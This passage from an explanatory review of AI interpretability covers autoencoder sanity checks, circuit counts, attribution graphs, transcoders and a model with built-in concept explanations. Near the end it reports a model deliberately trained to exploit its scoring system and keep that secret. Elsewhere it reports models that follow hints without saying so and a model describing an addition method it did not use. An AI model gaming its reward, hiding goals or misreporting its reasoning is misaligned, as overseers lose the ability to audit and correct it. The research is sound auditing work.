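A likely reason is that a random layer still turns "Tuesday" into much the same list of numbers whenever the word appears. An autoencoder can find a direction for the word, and the label "the word Tuesday" is correct. The label is faithful to the random network, but it doesn't describe anything learned in training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. In later layers of trained models, concepts responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few. The average label score did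 not reflect this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They either fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting points.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
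| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions weren't purely random, since in one, each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room to learn in thousands of dimensions. The near-tie still casts doubt on the tests, which people use to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

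A second experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known concepts. In the more realistic version, where some concepts were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus reproduce most of the activity without recovering most of the concepts behind it, and the rare concepts it misses may be the ones that matter to an auditor.

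### Several circuits for one behaviour

A list of concepts doesn't explain how a model gets from one to the next, so researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour being studied. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one circuit meets the usual criteria.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could calculate this in several ways, for example:

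- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The network was small enough that the team could check every possible circuit. They ran each one with the rest of the network switched off and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They tested this by changing the value of a step and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

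This case involves only one model, with known weights, unlike the Rashomon set. The explanations disagree because the criteria for a good explanation are loose. Running a circuit alone also brings back the missing-feature problem, because its neurons receive inputs they may never get in the full network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, training one network on more tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so results from tiny single-task networks may exaggerate the problem for them, but nobody can check every circuit in a large model to find out.

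Méloux and colleagues respond pragmatically to their own result, suggesting that an engineer can use either of two accounts if both predict how the model will behave and how to change it. An auditor has more reason to worry, because accounts that agree on every test so far may differ on the next input. Requiring each account to show why the parts it leaves out don't matter would rule out some accounts. Accounts can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that switch between a limited number of states.

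### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a language model produced one token, using internal units as steps between the prompt and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Anthropic released the tools publicly in May 2025.

The method traces a substitute model rather than the original. To build the substitute, Ameisen and colleagues first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the model's layers of neurons from their input. They then replace the neurons with the transcoder's units, which makes the substitute easier to read than the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the team excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

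To explain one prompt, they then keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add an error term wherever the units fail to reproduce a layer's output. The adjusted substitute gives exactly the original output for that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the units are right, because the error terms make up any shortfall. SHAP scores likewise add up to the prediction whichever value function is used.

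With these parts fixed, one unit's influence on another is the first unit's activity times a weight. If a "Texas" unit has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" unit, it contributes 2 to that unit's input. The contributions to each unit add up, so researchers can trace them back to the words of the prompt. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops at them. A full graph can have millions of links. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the units and error terms and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

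Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million units. Given a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected the units for naming a capital. Replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the experiments could have contradicted the graph's predictions.

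More systematic checks gave mixed results. One unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first unit in the original model. When the team disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Some agreement is also automatic, because the intervention method holds activity in earlier layers at chosen values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

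The researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method does badly when the key step is choosing where to attend. When asked a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model correctly chose option B. The graph showed that "B" came from the token "B" in the prompt, but not how the model knew that 1945 was right. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything on the scrambled tokens was an error term.

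Later work has reproduced the coverage on small models. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95, out of 1, on two measures of how much of a graph runs through units instead of error terms. High coverage doesn't show that the substitute works the same way as the original.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether transcoders are needed at all. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that often around half of the active units in later layers were close copies of single neurons. When they retrained a dictionary of about 32,000 units with another seed, about 94% of these copies reappeared, compared with about 9% of the other units. The copies also matched how the original layer responds to small changes in its input, while the other units mostly didn't.

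They then built a substitute from only the most active neurons, about 50 per token, plus a small trained correction. Its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than those of transcoders, but it reproduced the layers' activity less accurately. *Circuit Tracing* had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same without the correction.

Their claim that only neuron copies are stable is a little too strong, because about half of the 22,000 units that reappeared in their largest dictionary were not neuron copies. Transcoders also find specific things that neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

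### Stated reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it. After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, it was asked how and described the standard school method of carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but according to the attribution graph, the model used a different one. One path estimated a sum near 92, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95.

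A more systematic test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and found that hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. The thinking text mentioned the hint in 87.9% of these cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 32.9%. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

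Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss the hint about two thirds of the time. The thinking text is much more informative, but the count relied on keywords, so it could have included text that mentioned a hint without referring to its influence.

### Whether larger models make this harder

More capable models can compute more complex functions, so the informativeness theorem suggests that an attribution rules out less about their other outputs. This is consistent with the growth in circuits found by Méloux and colleagues, and with the finding by Heap and colleagues that label scores are worst at distinguishing random networks from trained ones when the networks are large.

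People may also get worse at noticing a false explanation. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled units even for simple addition. They thought one unit responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they could plot the unit's activity on all of them. There is no such complete list of reasons to refuse a request, so a wrong label there may be harder to catch.

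The main argument for optimism is that researchers can run experiments on a language model that are unavailable to a refused applicant, or even to a doctor studying a patient. They can repeat an input exactly, change one internal unit and check whether a predicted effect occurs. Such a test can show that a convincing explanation is false.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. The model had a habit of adding an unrequested rhyme after a poem. Suppressing the units related to the hidden goal cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The hidden goal explained less when the model suggested putting chocolate in soup. Most of the influence in that graph came through other paths, apparently because training had directly rewarded chocolate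 in recipes.

The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, which made the units much easier to recognise. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, because the relevant activity could be in an error term or in a unit that nobody tested. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation. Experiments on a model's internals also require its weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

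### Training a model to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs think it is a mistake to look for explanations in a model whose training never required them. Their alternative is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with explanations built in.

Just before the output, the model passes its activity through a layer of labelled concepts. The score for each possible token is then exactly

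score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

where the remainder is the part that no concept accounts for. If "Texas" contributes 2.5 to the score for "Austin", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 2.5. To train this layer, the team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

The model also learned to fill in randomly masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Masking a word to measure its importance therefore avoids the problem of strange inputs, but it doesn't settle which question the score should answer. With "never" masked in the bank's letter, the model can still infer from the rest of the text that the applicant probably pays on time. The score thus measures what the word adds to its context, much as conditional scores do for correlated features. If two sentences say the same thing, each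 can still seem unimportant when masked because the other remains.

The exact sum shows how the concepts produced the output, but not how the earlier layers computed the concepts. A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its calculated contribution would be exactly right, but the label would mislead a reader looking for discrimination.

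On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. A better test compared models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly reduced performance, but the reduction didn't grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Applying these results to the largest commercial models would be an extrapolation.

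A fixed library of concepts makes explanations easier to compare after retraining, though two retrained models could still give the same concepts different weights. The built-in explanations apply only to models trained this way, so a bank that has already rated its applicants' letters with an ordinary language model can't use Steerling-8B to explain those ratings.
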